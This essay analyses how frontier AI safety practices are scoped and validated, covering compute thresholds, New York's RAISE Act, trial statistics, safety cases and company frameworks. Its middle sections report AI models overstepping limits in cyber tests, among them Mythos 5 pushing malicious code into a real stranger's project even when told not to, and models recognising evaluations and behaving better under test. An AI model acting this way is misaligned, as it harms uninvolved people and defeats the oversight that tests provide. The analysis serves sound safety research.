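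Anthropic's recent figures count against this reply. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports a statement by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set new performance records. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the total includes the later training stages, so leaving those stages out can't explain the low figures. Kaplan's statement allows for exceptions, though, and a commenter on the same page as the shortform guesses that the largest Claude models took more.

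Under New York law, a developer with one model above the threshold is a frontier developer, but it must produce a transparency report only for models above the threshold. It might therefore have to report on its largest model but not on a cheaper model below the threshold that is better at hacking.

According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said that a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone could miss capable models, and that Anthropic has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June. The company expects the change to affect it more than most rivals because it believes it trains models more efficiently. That belief flatters the company, and outsiders can't easily check it. About half of the 1,102 notable models in the database that Our World in Data uses have no compute figure,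 and many of those are the newest leading models.

A lower training-compute threshold would also fail to account for the computing power a model uses while it works out an answer. Bengio and colleagues describe large gains from increasing this computing power. None of it counts as training, so two models with the same training total can differ widely in what they can do for an attacker with money to spend.

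### Measuring ability, size or spending instead

If the concern is what a model can do, a practice could define its coverage by measured capability. One possible measure is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea but pointed out that loss does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to write code and solve problems. Radar Digital reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index. A limit on loss alone could also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own risks.

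A score for the finished model avoids this problem but can hide the ability in question. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall scores predicted and worse on one that uses images. For a cyberattack test, the coding result matters much more than the overall score. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a study by the evaluation organisation METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Using ability to decide which models need an ability test is also circular, because somebody has to test a model to find out whether it needs testing.

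Company size is far easier to establish. Revenue appears in a company's accounts, and a revenue test spares start-ups the paperwork. New York also counts the revenue of affiliates, so a high-revenue parent company cannot avoid the rules by putting its model in a small subsidiary. But a well-funded laboratory with a powerful model and no customers yet would fall in the lower tier.

A threshold based on compute spending would cover that laboratory. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 used one. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), it defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on training compute. The bill also covered some cheaper models with abilities similar to a larger model's, if their compute cost more than $5 million. The 2026 amendment replaced the spending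 test with a revenue test, which narrowed the group of large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The final definition of a frontier model also omits the clause on cheaper models. Spending thresholds become outdated as computing gets cheaper and algorithms improve.

Four invented models show how much the choice matters:

- **A** took 3 × 10^26 operations and belongs to a company with billions in revenue, but is poor at hacking.
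- **B** is good at hacking and took only 5 × 10^25, at an equally rich company.
- **C** is also good at hacking and took 1.5 × 10^26. Its developer is a start-up that has spent $150 million on compute and sold almost nothing.
- **D** is an open-weight model, good at hacking, from a small laboratory that used 2 × 10^25 operations and spent $20 million.

| Boundary for the cyberattack test | A | B | C | D |
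|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10^26 operations | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Over 10^25 operations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Over 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Yes | No | No | No |
| Over $500 million in revenue | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Over $100 million spent on training compute | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Good result in a short hacking test | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Combining compute and revenue selects the one model that is no use to an attacker. The example is contrived, and a model as large as A would usually be among the more capable. Still, it suggests using the measures in sequence. A low compute threshold could determine who has to run a short, cheap hacking test, and the result could determine who has to run the full one. Deciding how much hacking ability is too much would remain a separate question about acceptable risk.

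### Models that stay inside the company

A requirement to test models "before release" does not cover models that a company keeps internal. Anthropic's latest capability chart includes three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scores well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, according to the Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

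There is a good case for including unreleased models. Thieves can steal them, and a model with access to its developer's systems can cause damage through them. The case against is mostly practical. Training produces many intermediate versions, most of which nobody will use, and fully testing each one would slow research for little gain in safety.

New York's law covers internal use in part. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so internal use does not trigger the public transparency report. But a large developer's framework must cover the decision to use a model "extensively" inside the company, a term the law does not define. The developer must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In Europe, the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research,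 development or prototyping before they reach the market, and a company could argue about how long that phase lasts.

A workable trigger for the cyberattack test might be when a model gets access to the company's own network or to more than a small group of staff. Outsiders would have trouble telling when this had happened. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the public cannot currently see what happens inside frontier labs, and proposes publishing how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that a proposed successor to New York's law would go further, giving regulators more authority to examine model development.

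### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models raise the opposite difficulty, because their release is easy to see but the developer loses control of what follows. New York's definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for modification or copying, so publishing the weights of a frontier model counts. The law defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold, and removing a model's safeguards can take a tiny fraction of that. The law therefore covers the original developer at the time of release and usually nobody afterwards. The Commission's 2025 guidelines have a similar gap, since someone who modifies a model generally becomes responsible as its provider only after using more than a third of the original training compute.

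Some people would exempt open-weight models, since universities and small companies depend on them and anyone can inspect them for faults. Europe partly does this by lifting some documentation duties from open-source models that don't pose systemic risk. An exemption makes little sense for the cyberattack test, because a company that finds a problem in a closed model can withdraw it, but copies of an open one stay in circulation. If anything, the test would have to be stricter for open models and include a version without the safeguards, since people will remove them soon after release. The burden would fall on developers like D's, which may have the least money for it.

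### How expectations about AGI move the boundary

Participants in the 2023 workshop listed different views on when AGI will arrive as a separate obstacle. These differences make it harder, among other things, to agree on which models and companies a practice should cover. Bengio and colleagues think progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically because AI speeds up AI research.

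People who expect AI progress to slow may accept the present thresholds or prefer rules for particular uses, such as hiring and medicine, and they see little reason to burden research inside companies. People who expect rapid acceleration want the rules to cover training and internal use, because the most dangerous model may be used inside a company before it is sold. Short timelines can also favor covering fewer companies. If the critical period is the next two years, only a handful of leading developers may matter, and a rule for them alone would be quicker to agree on. Over a longer period, followers and open-weight developers matter more, because they have time to reach today's frontier with much less compute.

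Forecasts have not settled which models and companies a practice should cover. Ho and colleagues extended past trends to estimate that by October 2028 AI would manage tasks that take a person about 17 weeks, with a range from 2.6 to 30 weeks. They warned that slower compute growth or a boost from AI research could make even this estimate wrong.

People who disagree about the future might still agree on a rule that changes which models a practice covers when a specified event occurs. The cyberattack test could start with released models and extend to internal ones once capabilities begin to improve twice as fast as before. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, their method typically detected such a doubling within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations in which nothing had changed. For a cyberattack test, a false alarm would lead to some unnecessary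 testing, which even a sceptic might accept. The same sceptic would be much less likely to accept a trigger that stopped training altogether.

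## Showing that a practice works

A developer that delays a model for a cyberattack test immediately loses sales and staff time. Before its rivals accept the same losses, they can reasonably ask what the benefit is. Answering them requires evidence that the test's scores track real danger and that delays prevent attacks. Each company relies on its own judgement when that evidence is missing, but good evidence could allow even people who disagree about when AGI will arrive to agree on the test.

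The evidence is thin on both points. Bengio and colleagues found that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models exploit loopholes in the tests. In a foreword to their report, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called risk management frameworks "still immature" and pointed to limited quantitative benchmarks and significant gaps in evidence. The researchers themselves describe a similar gap in evidence about harms. They consider it well documented that criminals use AI-generated content for fraud and blackmail, but systematic data on how often this happens and how much damage it does are limited. Without such data, it is hard to show that any practice has reduced these harms.

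### Why counting accidents is too slow

Researchers usually judge a safety measure by counting accidents before and after its introduction. This works for seat belts because car crashes are common. Suppose very severe AI-assisted cyberattacks happened twice a year, and a universal test cut this to once a year. If the attacks came independently and at a steady rate, researchers would need records covering about 23 years before the change and another 23 years after it to have an 80% chance of telling the improvement from luck.

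It is hard to show that a safety practice works because models change quickly, and a good result for one model may not hold for the next. METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, and a second summary (METR, 2026), on the successor Mythos 5.1, followed twelve weeks later. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked unauthorised targets in simulated cyber tests more often than two earlier OpenAI models did.

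Comparing companies instead of years would be quicker but not much better. There are only a few frontier developers, they differ in many ways besides their testing, and an attacker whom one company turns away can try another company's model.

### What 300 clean trials show

Developers therefore rely mostly on trials of the model itself. Suppose a company has trained its model to refuse requests for help with serious cyberattacks. Testers send it 300 such requests, and it refuses every one. Each request is a trial, and the model fails a trial if its answer gives real help.

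A perfect record does not mean that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate still compatible with the record, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after 300 trials without a failure, the testers can say only that the failure rate is below 1%. To lower the limit to one in a million, they would need about three million such trials.

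The more harmful requests people make, the lower the rate has to be. The right-hand column below is based on an assumed ten million such requests after release.

| Clean trials | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures still possible in ten million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 |

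A persistent attacker can also get past a safeguard that rarely fails. If it fails on 0.5% of requests, a rate that 300 trials without a failure cannot rule out, someone who sends 1,000 independent requests has a better than 99% chance of getting at least one useful answer.

Frequent failures are much easier to find than rare ones. When AISI tested the hacking skills of Mythos 5 in July 2026, the model went beyond the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At that rate, a tester would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such failure in 13 runs. But if the model had stayed within scope in all 43 runs, the true failure rate could still have been almost 7%.

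Real tests rarely meet the assumptions behind the 3/n rule. If the 300 requests are 30 requests in ten wordings each, they may provide little more evidence than 30 independent trials, which puts the limit near 10%. The rule also assumes that checkers notice every failure. If they catch only half, the limit doubles to 6/n.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic searched its own records for cases in which Claude models had broken into outside systems during cyber tests. After a scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts, the company had identified three incidents, but the search had missed a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access, and a fourth incident was among them. A much wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found the same four and nothing else as serious.

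Those figures also show how much the failure rate depends on what counts as a trial. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, while three in 141,000 is one in 47,000. The first rate is far lower, but Anthropic's software found signs of internet access in only about 2% of the larger set, and a model without outside access could hardly break into anyone else's system. AISI's rate of roughly one in five runs came from a different set-up with internet access deliberately turned on. None of the three is the definitive failure rate, and a company that wanted to look safe could report whichever was lowest.

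### Behaviour that a test does not reach

A test also reveals only the behaviour it brings out. In the most serious run in AISI's July incident, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real stranger's software project. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed that situation for AISI with simulated responses in place of the internet. They added as many as 16 clues that the stranger was a real person unconnected to the test, then either let the model continue its task or asked it about the situation.

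As the researchers added information, Mythos 5 more often answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when it carried on with the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. A developer that had only questioned Mythos 5 would therefore have judged it favorably. Five other models also frequently attacked where they had answered that doing so would cause harm, although the size of the gap between their answers and actions depended partly on how the researchers worded the question.

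When the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Someone who stopped after five runs would have had about an even chance of seeing no attack.

### When a model recognises the test

All these calculations assume that the model behaves in the test as it will after release. Suppose it recognises 270 of the 300 requests as a test and refuses them for that reason. Only the other 30 are evidence about ordinary use, so the upper limit on the failure rate is 10% instead of 1%. If it recognises every request as a test, the trials set no limit, however many are run.

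Bengio and colleagues reported that models had begun to distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. By autumn the problem was interfering with AISI's own research. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of the replay experiments because it showed too much awareness of the simulation for them to trust the results. Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's newer models, did much better than its predecessors, but its written reasoning more often mentioned that it might be under evaluation, and the researchers suspect this partly explains the improvement.

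XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because of better training or because of awareness of the test. The disagreement matters because both explanations predict the same clean test record but different behaviour after release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that awareness of evaluations may be more widespread than the company believes.

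Awareness of being tested can also make a result look worse. Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by stating that the target was part of the simulation, sometimes on very weak grounds. For example, it concluded that the stranger must be an AI agent too because the stranger's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues advise against dismissing this behaviour as a harmless misunderstanding, since some models state that they are in a simulation even when they are in real use. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

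Evaluators who follow this advice will treat a bad result as strong evidence against a model, but will give a clean result little weight unless they have good reason to think the model did not recognise the test. More realistic simulations should help, and AISI is working on them, but the models are improving too.

### What counts as a pass

A company could measure a model's score perfectly and still not know whether to release it. Aviation regulators have numerical targets for how rare a catastrophic failure must be, but frontier developers have no agreed equivalent. If a developer sets the limit on the cyberattack test at thirty puzzles out of forty, somebody should be able to explain what harm would follow from releasing a model that solves thirty-one. Participants in the 2023 workshop complained that such a criterion was missing, and the problem is worse for dangers that are harder to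 define than hacking.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on them. The companies' safety claims are also too general to prove or disprove. Cotra, who works on METR's investigations but writes in a personal capacity, therefore thinks that evaluators should focus on producing new evidence before they try to verify companies' claims.

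Criteria can also stop working as models improve. METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities. A test that is too easy shows that a model has passed a certain level but not by how much, so nobody can use it to check a threshold above that level until someone writes harder tasks.

### Safety cases

Since no single test is enough, many researchers want developers to combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The reader is meant to assume that the system is unsafe unless the argument is convincing. Other industries have used safety cases for decades, and regulators adopted them partly because accidents had shown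 that a plant could meet every design rule and still be dangerous.

A safety case has four parts, which for the cyberattack example might look like this:

- **Scope.** The model is available through the company's website, with its safeguards on. The case lapses if further training or better tools make the model more capable than a stated margin allows.
- **Objective.** The chance that the model causes a severe attack stays below a stated level.
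- **Argument.** The model cannot plan and carry out such an attack, and a person who could do the rest would not get the missing help from it.
- **Evidence.** The company supplies test results, reports from outside red teams and a forecast of how much users could improve the model after release.

As an illustration, Buhl and colleagues set the objective at less than a one in ten million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. By the 3/n rule, showing from experience alone that this objective is met would take about 30 million years without such an event. The case for safety therefore has to rest mostly on reasoning about how harm could occur.

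Combining evidence can make it easier to show that the probability of harm is very low. Suppose an attack can succeed only if the model is capable enough, its refusals fail and the company's monitoring misses the misuse, and each of these happens in at most one case in a hundred. If the three are independent, they all happen together in at most one case in a million, and the company needs hundreds of trials for each instead of millions for the whole. But independence is a strong assumption. A model that recognises tests could underperform in the capability test and refuse harmful requests in the safeguard test, and both results would be wrong for the same reason.

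Buhl and colleagues, who support safety cases, call the methodology early-stage and acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to assure the safety of systems with much more dangerous capabilities. Developers and regulators also lack the capacity to review safety cases properly. Even in older industries, there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work. Practitioners mostly consider them effective, but critics have long warned that they create false assurance.

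Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who study safety cases professionally, go further. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, they contend that AI researchers have borrowed the name and left out much of the method. In established industries, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. The versions proposed for frontier AI mostly begin when the model is finished and argue that it is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. The paper points out that aircraft engineers call a plane safe because of careful decisions made from the start of development, not merely because it did not crash in testing.

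One of their examples is a published template in which the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why the evidence supports it. In the similar example of the forty puzzles, the missing argument would explain why a model that fails them could not help with a real attack. Feakins and colleagues warn that safety cases without proper risk management behind them can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves whatever the company has already decided.

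Their advice to start earlier is sensible, because a developer can decide before training which dangerous material to leave out of the data. But it would not make AI as predictable as aircraft, since developers cannot yet calculate which abilities or habits a training run will produce the way engineers can calculate when a wing will break. A record of careful decisions would only partly make up for that. Feakins and colleagues still think the tests that AI researchers have developed could form an important part of a fuller case.

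### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's risk reports are among the closest things to a safety case that a frontier developer has published. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as very low but not negligible. By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The same post mentions an eleven-month gap, which Anthropic had not noticed at the time, in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content. A safety case that relied on that classifier would have been wrong during those months.

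The August report divides its argument on misalignment into eight main claims. Three of these are that models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment of an unknown and pervasive kind is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from several other kinds of misalignment. Readers can challenge each claim separately, which is one of the main advantages of a safety case.

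METR reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers tended to agree that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on the safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They describe their review as relatively lightweight and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report.

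Their reasoning can support the conclusion only for a short time. If a model is safe because it is not capable enough to do great harm, each more capable successor weakens the argument, and METR's hardest tasks had already failed to establish an upper limit on Mythos 5's capabilities. According to the blog post on the risk report, Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research had also saturated, meaning that models now score too well for the results to be informative. Without the capability argument, the case for safety would have to rest on alignment and safeguards, which METR found least persuasive.

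A related danger is that AI could take over research and development. METR (2026) had already judged in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that catastrophic risk from this was very low. METR's November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on much fuller access, agrees that the risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

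Access to confidential evidence did not remove the evaluators' uncertainty in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which reports that much of the confidential evidence they saw had "multiple plausible interpretations". If informed people cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, that threshold is a poor basis for a practice that several companies are meant to follow in the same way.

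### Acting on incomplete evidence

Even so, companies need not wait for proof that a practice works. Governments face the same choice in the evidence dilemma, and companies have sometimes chosen caution. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

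A safety practice can be worth its cost even when its benefit is too small to measure. Suppose testing a model for cyberattack capabilities delays its release by two weeks at a cost of $20 million, and a severe attack would do $10 billion of damage. The delay pays for itself if it lowers the chance of such an attack by 0.2 percentage points. Researchers could never detect that effect in accident statistics, but someone who thinks a capable model makes attacks noticeably more likely could reasonably believe the test achieves it.

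The argument's weakness is that its figures are invented. Anyone can justify almost any precaution, including one that does nothing, by imagining a large enough disaster. A useless test may even do harm if it persuades a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back. The argument is strongest for measures that are cheap and easy to undo, such as a short delay or extra monitoring. It is weaker for a long halt in training, which may cost a great deal whether or not the danger was real.

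Cotra similarly argues that companies should keep slowing down on their own when they need to, even though the science is immature, but that durable standards will require far more evidence than companies now produce. The cyberattack test could supply some of that evidence if several developers ran the same tasks on every model and kept the results. Researchers could then compare the scores with what attackers later managed to do with those models.

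## Writing exact requirements before they go out of date

In the 2023 survey, 98% of the experts agreed that developers should test their models for dangerous capabilities. Suppose someone adds five details to that principle, and 80% of its supporters accept any given detail. If people's views on one detail are unrelated to their views on the others, only about a third of the supporters (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33) will accept the whole text, even though all of them still support testing.

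A testing requirement must specify at least five things: which threat to test for, how hard to try to draw the relevant ability out of the model, what result triggers action, what that action is, and who decides. So far, each developer has made these choices for itself in its safety framework.

### How four companies fill in the details

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the frameworks of twelve companies. The table gives four companies' answers on every point except the testers' effort. Anthropic's entries describe version 2.2 of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

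| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main threats | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; automated AI research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons |
| What triggers action | Tiered capability thresholds | "High" or "Critical" capability | Usually a single critical level for each risk | The model would "uniquely enable" a described attack |
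| Action | Stronger safeguards, or a pause in training more capable models | Safeguards before release; at Critical, a halt to development until safeguards are adequate | Safeguards that the company "may" apply | Reduce the risk to "moderate", or stop development |
| Who decides | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by a safety group; a board committee can overrule them | Corporate governance bodies whose role is unclear | A leadership team |

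Even companies that worry about the same threat set different limits. One of Meta's limits is the fully automated takeover of a company network that follows best security practices. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the Critical level as the ability to find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. A model that broke into a single company using stolen passwords and known tricks could meet Meta's description but not OpenAI's.

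The testers' effort matters just as much. If a model solves a hacking puzzle in 10% of its attempts, a tester who allows one attempt will usually see it fail, but one who allows twenty has an 88% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% for its description of how it draws out a model's abilities. Anthropic and Microsoft got 75%, and five companies got 0%. Only Anthropic specified how often to test in terms of both time and training compute.

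The exact deadline for testing also caused problems. Anthropic (2026) reviewed the first year of its policy and found that it had technically broken the rules when one round of tests finished three days after the three-month deadline because staff were improving their methods. The company extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. It also admitted that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as giving the model several tries and keeping the best, which the deadline did nothing to prevent.

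A threshold can be unclear even when it includes numbers. One of Anthropic's thresholds applied to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, or only doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic settled on the first meaning in April 2026. Many frameworks use no numbers and refer to "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI included specific capability thresholds in a draft but removed them from the final version in August 2025. Its Grok 4 model, released the month before, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities.

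A requirement must also specify what happens when testers are unsure. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in its upcoming model Astra. More than three weeks and several evaluations later, the company concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. A rule that applies when a company "cannot rule out" a danger would have taken effect in early August, but one that requires a positive finding would not have taken effect until September.

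How much a safety measure requires also becomes clear only once the measure is specific. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. Executives who gladly promise "appropriate monitoring" might hesitate to commit to a fifth more computing. Constantin also reports that OpenAI was rewriting its framework while the decision on Astra was still open. A company may have good reasons for revising its rules when it first has to apply them to a model this capable, but outsiders need to see both the old and new texts to judge whether it has weakened them.

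### Grades for twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the risk-management non-profit SaferAI, scored the frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They based the criteria on an earlier proposal for adapting risk management from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries to AI. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, reducing them, and governance. A criterion scores 0% if the framework does not mention it and 100% if the framework is exemplary. Two researchers each scored different criteria, and two others checked all 780 scores.

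| | Identifying | Analysing and evaluating | Treating | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Cohere (lowest) | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median of all twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
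| Best answer to each criterion combined | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The bottom row shows the score of a hypothetical company that copies the best answer any of the twelve gave to each criterion. It would score three times the median without inventing anything. Governance has the most room for copying. For example, G42, a technology group from Abu Dhabi, scored 90% for its risk committee, while the median company scored zero on that criterion. The hypothetical company would score lowest on analysis and evaluation, which suggests that nobody has a good answer yet to questions such as how much risk is too much.

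SaferAI's percentages compare what companies wrote with an ideal that the researchers took from industries with decades of practice. They don't measure what a company does or whether its plan is any good. A developer could earn points for having a threshold that is far too high, and a careful developer that publishes little would score badly. SaferAI also helped to write G42's framework, which came third. AI Lab Watch, an assessment that covers more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% but Meta only 5%. SaferAI's scores are much more useful for finding the missing parts of a framework than for deciding which company is safest.

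Regardless of the exact scores, companies often use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for their most important decisions, including whether to pause. This wording leaves room for judgement when the science is uncertain, but makes it nearly impossible to show that a company broke its promise.

### No agreed level of acceptable risk

Older industries begin with the harm they want to prevent. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of American aviation, where failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. The British nuclear industry treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between such limits, a common principle is that operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

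Frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. But the risk also depends on who can use the model, what tools they have and how well their targets defend themselves. For example, the same hacking ability is more dangerous while a serious flaw in common software is unpatched. Yet ten of the twelve companies in the SaferAI assessment scored 10% or less for monitoring such outside changes.

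Some companies do say how much harm they consider severe. For weapons of mass destruction and cyberterrorism, xAI set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or over a billion dollars in damage. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Neither company said how likely such an event could be before it would hold a model back, and the amount of risk it accepts depends on that probability. A company that tolerates a one in a hundred chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people accepts ten expected deaths a year, while one that tolerates a one in ten million chance accepts 0.0001.

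OpenAI has two frameworks. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which addresses its legal duties, explains that the company's older Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on legal compute thresholds. Different purposes can justify different definitions, but when a single company uses two, it is harder for rivals to agree on a common one.

Many developers also judge marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline. The baseline may be a world without the model, the company's previous model or, in some frameworks, what rivals have already released. European transport regulation similarly requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the state of the art. But small increases over a moving baseline can add up. If each new model were 10% riskier than the last and developers accepted each increase, the total risk would more than double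 after eight releases.

Setting an absolute limit is difficult because there is little historical data on catastrophic AI accidents and no common unit for comparing a stolen bank account, a violated right and a death. Who sets the limit also matters. People who never use a model may be among its victims, which is a good reason not to leave the decision to the developer. In American aviation, the regulator sets the limit. For AI, some researchers have suggested panels of the public and other affected groups.

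Even an agreed limit would need a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities and safeguards can fail. Ziosi and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice calls for a margin and that companies often leave it out. Anthropic's early policy required one so that tests would give enough warning before a model became dangerous. The company later admitted that it could not confidently predict with its methods whether it had that margin.

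### Which problems a standard could solve now

Ziosi and colleagues list 39 open problems in managing the risks of frontier AI and sort them by why they remain open. Eight reflect a lack of scientific or technical consensus, 18 arise because frontier AI conflicts with established risk management, 12 are failures to carry out what people already agree on, and one has no label. The counts do not measure how serious each kind of problem is, and the researchers warn that an area may have few listed problems only because nobody understands it well enough to criticise it.

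The classification is still useful because each kind requires different work. Nobody knows how to design capability tests that remain valid as models improve, so a detailed standard for them would be largely guesswork, though more research could help. The limits on acceptable risk illustrate a conflict with established methods. Risk managers know how to combine severity and likelihood, but their method depends on a product having a known purpose and some record of accidents. Standards bodies would have to adapt it before they could require it.

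The implementation failures are the most promising place to start. Several concern documentation, incident reporting and consistent use of risk criteria, which involve much less scientific uncertainty. For the cyberattack test, a standard could already require every developer to publish the number of attempts, the tools the model had and the name of the person who approved its release, although agreeing on the passing score would take longer.

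### Three years for a standard, nine months for a code

An ISO standard usually takes about three years from the first proposal to publication. National members vote on whether to begin, and a working group of experts then writes a draft. After a committee comments on the draft, national bodies vote on the full text for twelve weeks. The text passes if two thirds of the participating members that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. If it then needs technical changes, members vote again for eight weeks. ISO also offers schedules of 18 and 24 months. It reviews published standards at least every five years.

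The slow procedure gives small countries and companies a say, and it brings out objections before anyone has to comply. But a standard proposed on the day Anthropic published its first safety policy, 19 September 2023, would have been due in September 2026. By July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) was at version 3.4, its ninth version. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the original as a set of capability levels with required safeguards and a commitment to pause if the company could not put them in place in time. The 2026 versions are built around published safety goals and reports on risk, with the old safety levels moved to an appendix. A standard copied from the first policy would therefore have required a design that Anthropic no longer used.

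The models change even faster than the policies. At the sixfold yearly rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, a compute threshold proposed at the start of a three-year standards process would be about 200 times too high by the time the standard came out.

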